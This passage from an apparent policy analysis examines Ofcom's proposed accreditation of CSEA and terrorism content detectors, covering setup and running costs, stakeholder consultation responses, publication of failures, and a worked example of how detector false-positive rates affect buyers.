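PUBLIC's estimates for the whole scheme are:

| | Audit only | Audit and independent testing |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up | £233,000–£1.8 million | £1.2–£9.3 million |
| Each year afterwards | £146,000–£628,000 | £340,000–£1.1 million |

Testing makes the scheme about five times as expensive to set up and about twice as expensive to run. These estimates are rough and based partly on only seven survey responses. PUBLIC expected 40 to 80 applicants in each accreditation period. If Ofcom passed on the extra set-up cost to the first group, each applicant would pay between about £12,000 and £190,000. Most companies could probably afford the lower figure, but the higher one could rule out a small developer.

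Ofcom could have avoided much of the legal difficulty by limiting independent testing to false alarms, which requires no illegal material. If a detector flags none of 30,000 randomly chosen harmless images, the tester can be 95 percent confident that its false-positive rate is below about 0.01 percent. Ofcom would still have to respect the privacy of the people in the pictures. It would also need the developer's own figure for the true-positive rate, since a detector that never flags anything would pass this test. But the test would check for the error most likely to harm innocent people, and it would probably cost far less than a full one.

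### What developers, platforms and campaigners wanted

Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology Annex 7* (2026) describes many of the responses to the 2024 consultation, several of which concerned the test data. The National Crime Agency (NCA) said that testing every product on the same real abuse images could build trust, but asked who would supply and store them legally. It also wanted the ratio of harmless to illegal items to be stated. That ratio affects precision and F1, as in the earlier example with 7 percent harmful messages, but not the two error rates. Videntifier, which responded on hash matching, suggested that developers report results on named industry databases or a standard test database.

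Ofcom decided not to require particular datasets. It argued that if it did, it could not easily tell whether a developer had run the test honestly or had processed the data to improve its score. This is a good objection to relying on developers' own tests, but it also applies to any results they submit for the audit without independent verification. Ofcom could have addressed it by doing the testing itself.

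X wanted Ofcom to evaluate products continuously on X rather than on hypothetical services. Ofcom replied that it won't know which platform a product is for when it accredits the product, and that it can consider testing on the actual platform before sending a notice. X's request fits the medical evidence that a model can work in one hospital and fail in another. Ofcom's answer is also fair if it runs those later tests, which are optional.

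Google asked Ofcom to accept measures that platforms already report under other laws, such as the EU's Digital Services Act. Ofcom said these could be useful evidence. An assessor who accepts them will need to find out how each platform calculated them, because the figures in the first EU reports weren't comparable.

Cyacomb, a developer of detection technology, proposed accrediting hash matching as a general method so that each product wouldn't need its own approval. Ofcom refused because it wants to know that each developer has checked its own product. Cyacomb also asked for questions about what a technology can do to be kept separate from questions about how a customer deploys it, so that a new deployment wouldn't require a new accreditation.

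Civil-society groups disagreed about what accreditation should be for. The NSPCC, a children's charity, and the Internet Watch Foundation, which works to remove child sexual abuse images, wanted it to become a respected public certificate. The foundation compared it to the Kitemark, a British safety label. Open Rights Group, Big Brother Watch and the Internet Society were more concerned about surveillance, and wanted the effects on human rights assessed before accreditation. X and others argued that scanning encrypted messages inevitably weakens the encryption. Ofcom will consider rights and encryption when it decides whether to send a notice.

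### Whether failures will be public

Under PUBLIC's proposed process, a product that fails would get a rejection letter. Giving reasons and allowing an appeal would be optional. Products that pass would go into a catalogue and Ofcom's annual report, but PUBLIC didn't propose a list of products that fail.

Ofcom must by law publish the annual report, which it says covers technology it is considering or has accredited. If the report names products under consideration, a reader might notice one that never appears as accredited, but couldn't tell whether it had failed, the developer had withdrawn it or the assessors hadn't finished. The draft standards don't require Ofcom or the developer to publish scores, error rates or unsuccessful applications. A developer could presumably fail, improve its evidence and pass on a later application without buyers learning of the failure.

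Ofcom has a practical reason to be cautious about naming products that fail accreditation. Developers do not have to apply, and some would not if a rejection could lose them customers. Ofcom acknowledges that too few applicants could leave it with no accredited product to require.

But developers also need a reason to apply. Potential applicants told PUBLIC they wanted commercial benefits, such as greater credibility and an advantage when bidding for contracts. Ofcom says accreditation isn't like a Kitemark and doesn't mean Ofcom approves of a product, but some developers will probably advertise their accreditation as a sign of quality. If they do, buyers should be able to see the results behind it.

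### What a buyer learns from a pass

Suppose a platform checks 10 million images a day, 100 of them illegal, and is choosing between three detectors. Each would catch 90 of the illegal images, but their false-positive rates differ:

| | Detector A | Detector B | Detector C |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Harmless images flagged per day | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
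| Share of flagged images that are illegal | 8.3% | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| Accuracy | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

Detector C gives moderators a hundred times as many false alarms as Detector A. If the platform suspended accounts without checking the flags, it could wrongly accuse tens of thousands of people a day of sharing images of child abuse. Assessors might accredit all three detectors if their developers had equally good evidence, or they might decide that C was unsuitable. A buyer who knew only that A and B had passed couldn't choose between them, but could choose easily using their published error rates.

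A pass means that assessors have examined things an error rate doesn't show, including how the developer chose its data, whether it monitors the product, and how it handles attacks and updates. An error rate published without that information might come from an easy test set or an old version of the product. The audit could therefore make a published error rate more trustworthy, but it can't replace one.

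Buyers especially need outside help with these detectors because they can't easily test them. To measure how much a detector misses, a platform would need a collection of illegal images, which it generally can't lawfully assemble. Independent researchers face the same obstacle, so nobody is likely to test these products the way the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis alert.

Ofcom could give buyers much of what they need without running any tests. Applicants already have to send it their false-positive rates and other results, so publishing a short summary for each accredited product would take little extra work. The summary could give both error rates, the kind of data used, the product version, the date and any significant drop in performance on outside data. Google warned that information about detection systems could help people evade them, so Ofcom could keep the results for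 particular kinds of content confidential.
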